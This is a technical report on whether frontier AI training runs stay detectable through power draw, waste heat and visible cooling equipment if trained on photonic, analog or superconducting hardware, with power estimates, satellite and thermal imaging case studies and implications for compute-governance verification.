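# Whether power, heat and construction would still reveal frontier AI training on non-GPU hardware

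## Why large training runs are physically visible, and what a change of hardware puts in doubt

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The computer feeds data through the network, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, changes every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and a run's size is the total number of these operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, put the largest run of known size as of mid-2026, which trained xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Frontier runs, the largest of their time, have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

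No single chip can do this in a useful time. The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a kind of chip originally designed for drawing images and now used for much of the world's AI work. Its peak speed is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a run achieves only a share of peak speed, called its utilization. At 40% utilization, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, which is twice the Grok 4 figure. Finishing in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second. This report uses that 100-day run as its reference run.

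A developer could train on fewer chips for longer, but chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a run that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on a run's length at about nine months and expected frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

The chips also need to work closely together. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the chips must pool their results before any of them can continue. This requires very fast links, which are easier and cheaper to build over short distances. The chips can still be spread out somewhat. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network that joins tens of thousands of GPUs in several buildings across one region. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the first phase of that gigawatt-scale cluster as the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models.

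### What stands on the site

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. AI data centers concentrate much more power in a small space than other data centers do. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 or so that racks in other data centers commonly draw. Moving air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large machines outside the building release it to the atmosphere. A substation brings in power from the grid, and a row of backup generators, usually diesel, provides power during outages.

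IT power is the electricity used by the servers, including their chips, and by the switches that connect them. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total facility power divided by IT power, so it cannot fall below 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes the usual PUE, an average over some period, from peak PUE, which is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value.

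Computing capacity needs a common unit too, since sites use different chips. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, so a site with 100,000 H100e may contain no H100s.

The newest figures from Epoch AI, in a copy of its database from November 30, 2026, cover 99 AI data centers. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power capacity and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Average consumption runs at 60–80% of capacity. The list is far from complete: Epoch AI estimates that it holds 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. These are the five largest sites by IT power, with a last column that divides capacity by power:

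| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The reference run would occupy about a tenth of Colossus 2.

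### The detectability argument

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through computing hardware, for example through export controls on chips or a duty to report very large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is its standard statement. The paper argues that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas computing hardware is physical and has four properties that help a regulator: it is detectable, its owner can exclude others from it, it comes in countable units with measurable speeds, and very few companies make it.

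The case for detectability starts with the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, the network between servers or cooling. That much power requires an industrial building the size of several football fields, large cooling and electrical plant, up to several billion dollars, and a long process of permits and power allocation. Each of these leaves traces that an outsider can look for.

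Sastry and colleagues noted that some sites might be underground or inside other industrial facilities, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer. They also pointed out that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it, and that spreading training over many sites would weaken the whole argument that large runs are physically visible.

Later proposals rely quite heavily on detectability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. One of the eight, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), relies on the "distinctive thermal signatures" of large data centers and on the visibility of their transmission lines. Baker and colleagues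 (2025) are more guarded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they expect satellite and infrared images to help mainly when inspectors can then visit the suspect site.

Almost all of this reasoning assumes today's digital chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss other hardware only in a footnote, where they call optical computing mostly speculative and add that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. That is surely right, but the heat a run gives off and the substation it requires depend on how many megawatts it draws, which depends on the hardware as well as the number of operations. More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) left optical, quantum and brain-like hardware out of its survey and described governance of the optical and quantum kinds as less explored.

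### Electricity in, heat out

One part of the argument holds for any computer whatever. Draw an imaginary boundary around a site. Conservation of energy requires that

power in = heat out + other energy carried out + rate at which energy builds up inside.

For a computer in steady operation, the last two terms are close to zero. An aluminium smelter ships out part of the energy it uses as chemical energy in the metal, but a data center's product is information. The stored bits of a trained model hold a few joules at most, while a site that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days takes in about 9 × 10^14 joules. Light leaving through optical fibres carries a trivial amount of power. Energy cannot keep building up inside either, because the equipment would soon overheat. Batteries and tanks of cold water can shift the balance by hours, which makes little difference to a run that lasts months. So practically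 all the power that enters the site leaves as heat.

That equation does not depend on the substrate, meaning the physical technology that does the computing, so it would hold equally for a machine that computes with light. But it does not determine how many watts a given run needs, and a new substrate could change that number. If new hardware did ten times as many operations per joule, measured over the whole site, the same run in the same time would need a tenth of the power and give off a tenth of the heat.

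Although Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are not strictly GPUs, they are also digital silicon chips and work on similar principles. Three other technologies would be a real departure from GPUs.

Photonic processors do arithmetic with light. Their optical circuits weaken, shift and combine beams to perform a set of multiplications and additions as the light crosses the chip. The lasers, memory and converters between light and digital signals still use electricity.

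Analog in-memory processors store a network's weights as electrical conductances in a grid of memory cells, apply the inputs as voltages, and read the answer from the currents that add up along each wire. This saves the energy of moving weights between memory and processor, but the results are less exact, and converters must turn them back into digital numbers.

Superconducting computers use circuits that carry current without resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero and need extremely little energy to switch a bit. The refrigeration plant that keeps them that cold uses many times more electrical power than the circuits give off as heat.

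### Signal, identity and quantity

To say that a training run is "visible" is to make several claims at once, and a change of hardware affects them differently.

A training site emits heat in proportion to the power it uses, whatever hardware it runs on, because energy is conserved. Whether anyone can detect that heat or other signs of the site depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts and may fail to reveal smaller ones, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open analysis. The 10-megawatt threshold describes what a camera can record. They equate it with 10,000 H100e, which follows from the data sheet of an H100 server, so on hardware ten times as efficient the same 10 megawatts would correspond to 100,000 H100e.

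Heat alone doesn't show that a site is training AI. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, a combination that separates modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories. But other industries also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A data center that trains a model can also look the same from outside as one that answers users' questions with a finished model. Identifying AI training is already difficult with GPUs, and new hardware could make it harder if the site needed different equipment around the building, or less of it.

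Does the size of the signal reveal the amount of computing? Here the reasoning depends most on knowing the chips. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, then, unless it has direct information, infers the likely type of chip from records of who owns which chips, and only then arrives at H100e. The table above gives some idea of what rides on that inference. New Carlisle has 83% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 55% of its capacity, because Amazon uses its own chips there. (The capacities are themselves partly products of Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, so the last column is not an independent measurement.)

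The conversion from power to computing capacity also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that capacity per watt at the record-holding sites grows about 1.4-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a similar rate for chips, about 1.6-fold. Analysts can keep up with this change as long as manufacturers publish data sheets and sell their chips in large numbers. A photonic or superconducting machine might have neither data sheets nor sales records, and its true capacity could then be many times what a GPU-based estimate would give for the same power.

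## From the size of a training run to megawatts

The power a site needs for a training run depends on the total number of operations C, the duration T in seconds, the utilization U, the PUE, and the hardware's energy efficiency E. E is the peak number of operations per second per watt of IT power.

The reference run shows how they combine. Its 10^27 operations, divided by 8.64 × 10^6 seconds (100 days) and by 40% utilization, give its peak speed of about 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second. If each watt of IT power supports 1.66 × 10^12 operations per second, that peak speed takes 174 megawatts. Cooling and other building loads add a fifth at a PUE of 1.2, which brings the whole facility to 209 megawatts, or about 210. As a single expression, with P for facility power in watts:

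P = (C × PUE) / (T × U × E)

P is the site's capacity, the power that the substation and cooling plant must be able to handle when all equipment runs at its rated maximum. The electricity meter would show a lower average. If the site ran at 60–80% of capacity, the range Epoch AI gives for data centers in general, the reference run would draw 125 to 170 megawatts on average.

### Operations, duration and utilization

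A common approximation for training a language model is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), two as the data passes forward through the network and four as the corrections pass back. A model that uses 2 trillion weights on every token and trains on 80 trillion tokens would take about 10^27 operations. Later stages of training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score, add to the total and are harder to count from outside. Leading developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation, so C for a recent model is usually an outsider's estimate.

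The developer chooses how long a training run lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The reference run's 100 days is therefore realistic. A developer willing to wait nine months, roughly the longest that makes economic sense, could do the same run with about 77 megawatts.

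Utilization is the least visible of the five. Chips lose time when they wait for data, when they exchange results with one another, and when a fault stops the run. How much they lose depends on the software and the network as well as the chips, and none of it can be seen from outside the building. The 40% in the reference run is an assumption. At 30% the site would need 280 megawatts, and at 50% about 167.

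### Where the watts go

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its rated power, both taken from its data sheet, gives too high a value of E for the site, because the other equipment the chip needs also draws power. Epoch AI accounts for this equipment in two steps. It first includes the ordinary processors, memory and network hardware in the server around the chips. It then adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, a figure it takes from expert advice and from the reference design of the GB200 NVL72, the Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs. Together the two steps bring total IT power to about 1.74 times the chips' rated power.

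Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power of this rack at 2,090 watts per GPU, of which the server accounts for 1,833. The 1.74 ratio then implies a rated power of 1,200 watts for the GPU itself. With a PUE of 1.2, the full budget for one GPU looks like this:

| Part of the site | Watts per GPU | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, rated power | 1,200 | 48% |
| Rest of the server | 633 | 25% |
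| Other IT equipment | 257 | 10% |
| Cooling and other building loads | 418 | 17% |
| Total | 2,508 | 100% |

At a PUE of 1.4, the GPU's share drops to 41%. A December 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* similarly found that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers.

The power used by other components limits how much a better chip can save by itself. If a new processor did the GPU's work with no electricity and everything around it stayed the same, IT power would fall from 2,090 watts to 890, a factor of only 2.3. To cut power further, new hardware has to save energy in the memory, the network and the ordinary processors too, or do without some of them.

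A chip's reported efficiency also depends on which components' power the maker counts. A GPU in this rack performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. That is 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) if we count only the GPU's own rated power, but 2.4 TOPS/W if we count its share of the rack's IT power. A photonic or analog chip that reaches 4.2 TOPS/W in a laboratory test that excludes its memory and control electronics has therefore not yet matched the GPU rack.

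The baseline value of E, 1.66 × 10^12, comes from a working Nebraska data center full of Google's own TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has a peak of 3.93 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second and 237 megawatts of IT power. The power figure is more certain because Epoch AI could check the cooling equipment against a permit. Epoch AI had to infer which TPU generations the buildings hold to estimate the computing capacity, and it applied the 1.74 ratio from Nvidia's rack to servers that Google designed.

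Still, the result is a reasonable middle value. The same method gives 1.36 × 10^12 for H100s and 2.4 × 10^12 for the newer GB200 rack, and whole sites differ for similar reasons. The 14% allowance for other IT equipment is also uncertain, as Epoch AI's 90% range for it runs from 0 to 35%.

PUE is the best known of the five terms. Epoch AI's default values of 1.2 and 1.4 are based on several published averages. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports 1.44 for data centers of 30 megawatts or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025. Peak PUE should be slightly above the average because cooling takes more power on hot days.

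A larger error can arise when a company announces a power figure without saying whether it means IT power or the whole facility. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this is IT power and a 10% chance that it is total facility power.

### How the answer moves

The following table changes one term of the reference run at a time. The energy column assumes all equipment operates at its rated power for the whole run.

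| Change to the reference run | Facility power (MW) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 500 |
| Duration doubled to 200 days | 105 | 500 |
| Utilization doubled to 80% | 105 | 250 |
| Utilization halved to 20% | 420 | 1,000 |
| PUE of 1.4 | 245 | 590 |
| H100s throughout | 255 | 610 |
| GB200 racks throughout | 145 | 350 |

Doubling either the duration or the utilization halves the power. A run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips but uses the same total energy, so the site is smaller and gives off its heat over a longer time. Doubling utilization also halves the number of chips needed for the same work, but the run still takes 100 days, so it uses less energy. The actual saving would be somewhat less than half, because a chip that spends less time waiting draws more power. If a developer managed both, the site would need about 52 megawatts.

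The uncertainties compound when they all shift the estimate in the same direction. With 50% utilization, GB200 racks and Google's average PUE of 1.09, the reference run needs about 105 megawatts. With 30% utilization, H100s and a PUE of 1.4, it needs about 400 megawatts. An analyst who knows the size and length of a run but little else can therefore estimate its power demand to within a factor of two of 210 megawatts. Even the low end of that range is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold for satellite images.

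### Why the number format has to match

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit value is more precise than an 8-bit one, but it takes up twice the memory and needs a larger circuit to multiply. Most AI chips can therefore do more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones with about the same power.

Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, had 200,000 chips of the H100 family in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the site's performance as 2.0 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. That is 10^15 per chip, about half the chip's 8-bit peak.

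The count C, however, does not depend on the format, because a multiplication is one operation whether the numbers have 8 bits or 16. So if an analyst divides the size of a 16-bit run by the hardware's 8-bit speed, the power comes out at half its true value. For the reference run, that gives 210 megawatts instead of 420. Dividing the size of an 8-bit run by a 16-bit speed doubles the answer. The utilization figure also has to refer to the same peak as the speed, because 40% of an H100's 8-bit peak is 80% of its 16-bit peak.

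Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in AI training between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. Epoch AI now rates all sites by their 8-bit speed because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Some steps in such runs may still need more bits, in which case the right value lies between the 8-bit speed and the speed at higher precision.

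Nvidia's data sheets introduce another factor of two because they usually list speeds "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips certain multiplications by zero. The H100's listed speed with sparsity is 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI halves this figure because, as far as it knows, frontier training does not use sparsity.

### The largest runs so far

The reference run is now about as large as the largest real training run. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at just under 10^27 operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the article's estimates to Epoch AI.

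*Power & grid demand* reproduces a list of earlier models from Epoch AI's database. The last column below applies the reference run's conditions to each model, so it compares sizes and does not estimate the power each run drew. Older hardware needed more power for the same work.

| Model | Developer | Operations | Facility power under reference conditions (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | just under 10^27 | 210 |
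| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 105 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4 × 10^26 | 83 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.2 × 10^26 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6 × 10^25 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 |

GPT-5 broke the pattern of earlier models in the series, each of which was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for its main training stage to continue that pattern. OpenAI used less than a tenth of that. A developer's best model at a given moment may thus come from a run much smaller than the largest to date. Under reference conditions, a run of GPT-5's size would need a site of only a little over 10 megawatts.

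How much power did Astra's training take? OpenAI has not published a figure, but it is possible to work one out from the number of chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips in NVL72 racks, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported. (The body of that article has 100,000 server racks instead of GPUs. At 72 GPUs to a rack these would need 15 gigawatts of IT power, nearly as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database together, so the headline must be right.)

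Huang's description fits two products, the GB200 and the later GB300. Epoch AI's values for these give 100,000 GPUs an IT power of 209 or 222 megawatts. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would need 250 to 310 megawatts.

That is more than the reference run needs for about the same number of operations. If they were GB200s, 100,000 GPUs would have a peak of 5 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, and at 40% utilization they would finish 10^27 operations in 58 days. If the run instead took 100 days, the average utilization was only about 23%, or OpenAI did part of the work in 16-bit arithmetic, or some of the GPUs joined late. Public information doesn't settle which. Even here, where the chip type and the approximate number of chips and operations are all known, an outsider has to assume either the duration or the utilization to calculate the other.

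Published estimates of actual power draw are older and sparser. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the highest average draw of any run in Epoch AI's database, which was just over 100 megawatts in August 2026, shortly before Astra's release. The reference run's average draw of 125 to 170 megawatts is somewhat higher, about what one would expect from a run twice the size of Grok 4 on more efficient chips.

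### A site's capacity and a run's share of it

A 210-megawatt site may be doing something other than a 10^27-operation training run. Developers divide their computing capacity among the final training of new models, many smaller experiments, and inference (answering users' requests with finished models). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e for all three uses at the end of 2025. The reference run would have occupied 8% of that capacity.

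The division is hard to see from outside, partly because a data center's owner is often not its user. Colossus 1 was the first site in Epoch AI's records large enough for the reference run, reaching 200,000 H100e in February 2025. SpaceXAI owns it, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the largest run that a site could complete in a given time, based on its known power and assumptions about the other terms. In December 2025, Lee used this kind of calculation to find that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Lee expected such capacity to go into more and larger experiments as well as final training runs.

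A training run that used every chip at Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database, could reach about 10^28 operations in 100 days at 40% utilization. If the operator gave a tenth of the chips to the run and used the rest to serve users, the run would reach about 10^27 operations, but the substation and cooling plant would be the same size.

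## Heat and cooling equipment seen from above

A site that draws 210 megawatts has to get rid of 210 megawatts of heat, and its cooling plant must be large enough to do this on the hottest day of the year. Most of that plant usually stands outdoors. An analyst who can recognise and count the machines in a satellite image can therefore estimate how much power the site can use, without knowing which chips are inside.

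### From the chip to the open air

The cooling equipment outside the building depends on how the water loop gives up the heat it collects from the metal plates on the chips. Epoch AI describes two common methods. An air-cooled chiller, like a refrigerator, moves heat from the water into a refrigerant, and fans draw outside air over the hot refrigerant coils. From above it looks like a long box with many small fans, 24 on each unit at Stargate Abilene. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second water loop, which runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. This type of chiller usually stands indoors, so a satellite image shows only the towers, which have a few very large fans.

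Some sites also use dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes of coolant without refrigeration. They need less electricity but work only while the coolant is warmer than the air.

Evaporation greatly reduces the size of the cooling plant. Fans have to move about 17,000 cubic metres of air per second to remove 210 megawatts of heat if the air warms by 10 °C. Evaporating about 90 litres of water per second would absorb the same heat.

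Data centers with racks of 10 kilowatts or so can manage with ordinary fans and air conditioners, and may have little to show outside.

Counting cooling units requires detailed images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that a cooling tower's fans are distinct in high-resolution images, while a chiller's fans are generally distinct only when pixels are smaller than 30 centimetres. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which can show cleared land and new buildings but are too coarse to show fans.

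### Estimating power from fans and towers

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible from above: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. A simple formula then leads from the cooling units to IT power, which peak PUE converts into total facility power:

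IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so total cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power.

One building at Google's Omaha site, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the site lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow is equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 212 megawatts. That is within 1% of the model's estimate. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power behind those towers would be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Both cooling figures are ratings, so their agreement confirms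 the size of the plant but doesn't show how much heat it actually releases.

Omaha is one of two cases in which Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity, and the model's predictions were nearly perfect in both. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the reference run's 174 megawatts of IT power, that range is about 125 to 245 megawatts. Judging by product specifications, an estimate could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its operator runs it.

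These figures may somewhat understate the model's error. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, after larger errors at first, so errors could be larger at a site with unfamiliar equipment. The Federation of American Scientists gives a wider range for the first Colossus site, where Epoch AI's calculations ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published capacity of 300. Other evidence can narrow such a range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI's six estimates from cooling equipment, chips and direct reports put each building's total facility power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

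The worst known error occurred at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model's resulting estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers blow air over coils without evaporating water, so they need far more fan area to remove the same heat. For example, the seven cooling towers at Omaha have about the same capacity as 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the estimate was absurd, but it might have missed an error of a factor of two.

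Standard Amazon Web Services buildings are harder to assess from above because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, though they can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model, but expects their design to become less workable as racks draw more power.

### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

In January 2026, xAI was advertising Colossus 2 as the first AI site to use a gigawatt, with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI disagreed in a statement that Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported and 3DTested reposted. Epoch AI said the site was running but had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run that many GPUs at full power even in winter. It did not expect the site to reach a gigawatt before May.

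The evidence from the cooling equipment was strong enough to contradict the company's claim of 550,000 GPUs. At about 2,090 watts of IT power per GPU, the figure for the GB200 rack, that many GPUs would need 1,150 megawatts, more than three times the visible cooling capacity. The claim would have failed even if the true cooling capacity was twice the estimate.

Later images support Epoch AI's findings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole facility must have passed a gigawatt between the April and June dates. Cooling equipment was less useful for predicting the pace of construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast that the site would reach a gigawatt in February.

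The count is easy to reproduce. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site in August 2025 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts. Epoch AI counted 121 about two weeks later and estimated the same capacity. SpaceX later reported 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first group of GPUs in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and converts it to 239 megawatts of IT power. In June, estimates of IT power were about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the gas turbines, compared with the 946 that Epoch AI derived from the filing. Both cooling estimates were a little low, but well within a factor of 1.4 of the figures derived from the filing.

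### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could release, but not whether it is releasing any. Ordinary photographs contain a few clues about that.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked for signs of operation at four buildings in Inner Mongolia, whose cooling equipment implied 286 megawatts of IT power. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments and a turning blade moves in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth showed none, and a public disclosure implied that it was complete but not yet in use as of September 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* also relies on coloured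 artifacts on many fans, as well as on cars parked at the entrances.

A moving fan is good evidence that the cooling system is on. Still fans and a lack of vapor are much weaker evidence that it is off, because an operator may not need every fan on a cold day, and vapor appears only in suitable weather above towers that evaporate water. Analysts also cannot convert the artifacts that moving fans leave in satellite images into megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the images do not show how fast the fans are turning, and the heat they remove depends on that speed.

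### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from surfaces, and software converts its strength into a temperature. The conversion needs corrections for the atmosphere and for emissivity, which is how strongly a material radiates at a given temperature. *HeatMat* (2026), which describes a simulator of heat in cities, cites missing corrections of this kind as the reason its simulated temperatures differ from those in an image from the US satellite Landsat.

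Even a perfect temperature map doesn't give a site's power. Most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, while a thermal camera mainly records the temperature of the solid surfaces around them. The air's temperature rise equals the heat it carries away per second divided by the product of its mass flow rate and specific heat capacity, so doubling the airflow halves the rise for the same number of megawatts. Sunlight also warms roofs and concrete, whether or not the computers inside are running.

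Each pixel records an average temperature, so a larger pixel shows less of the warmth from a small source. Landsat produces surface temperatures at 100 metres per pixel every 16 days. *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016) puts the smallest temperature difference that thermal satellites of this class can resolve at 0.2 to 1 °C, averaged over a pixel.

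Suppose the reference run's site has 120 air-cooled chillers of about 30 square metres each, all within a single Landsat pixel, and their surfaces are 10 °C warmer than the surroundings. They cover 3,600 of the pixel's 10,000 square metres and raise its average temperature by 3.6 °C, which is easy to detect. Hardware ten times as efficient would need 12 chillers, which would raise the average by 0.36 °C, close to the detection limit. A single chiller would raise it by 0.03 °C and be undetectable. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, the same chiller would fill two or three pixels and show the full 10 °C difference.

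Images that sharp are now on sale. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-1 in June 2023, with an infrared camera that had a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). In December 2025, SatVu published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company's description in Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025), warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguish the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. Such an image is useful for checking whether a known site is running, but not for telling a bitcoin mine from an AI site.

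SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, followed on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. One satellite cannot watch many places often, but DataCentreNews UK reports that a future SatVu constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

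SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is too strong for a single image, because infrared light does not pass through thick cloud. According to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) satellite record, HotSat-2 crosses the equator northbound at noon, which means it crosses southbound around midnight. The night images should be more useful, because at noon the sun heats everything in view.

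Drones avoid the cloud problem by flying below the clouds. SynMax, a company that sells drone surveys, photographed Fairwater with a thermal camera in August 2026 and found cool roofs beside a warm cooling array, which it judged to be under partial load. The midday sun had warmed the concrete and reduced the contrast. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes a 52-megawatt unit in Texas that was already running in January 2026 while an industry database listed it as under construction. But drones need access to the airspace, so they are little help where a government doesn't want the site inspected.

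### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If waste heat warmed the ground for kilometres around, even low-resolution public satellite data could reveal large sites. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported such warming in *The data heat island effect*. They combined surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. For each site, they compared the temperature when operations began with the average over the preceding months or years. Land at the sites was 2.07 °C warmer on average and 9.1 °C warmer in the most extreme case. They measured an average rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

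Waste heat is too small to explain the reported warming around data centers. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) points out that most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 megawatts. A surface at 15 °C radiates about 5.4 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. The land within 4.5 kilometres of a data center covers 64 square kilometres, so keeping it 1 °C warmer would take roughly 340 megawatts to offset radiation alone, plus more to replace the heat carried off by wind.

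Judge and the blogger Andy Masley attribute the warming to concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb sunlight like any other built surface. This is a more plausible cause than waste heat at the sites themselves, but it doesn't explain why Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden step at the opening date, since roofs and car parks are in place well before then. Waste heat wouldn't produce a sudden step either, because data centers power up gradually. The step therefore raises doubts about the method, which did not include new warehouses or similar buildings for comparison.

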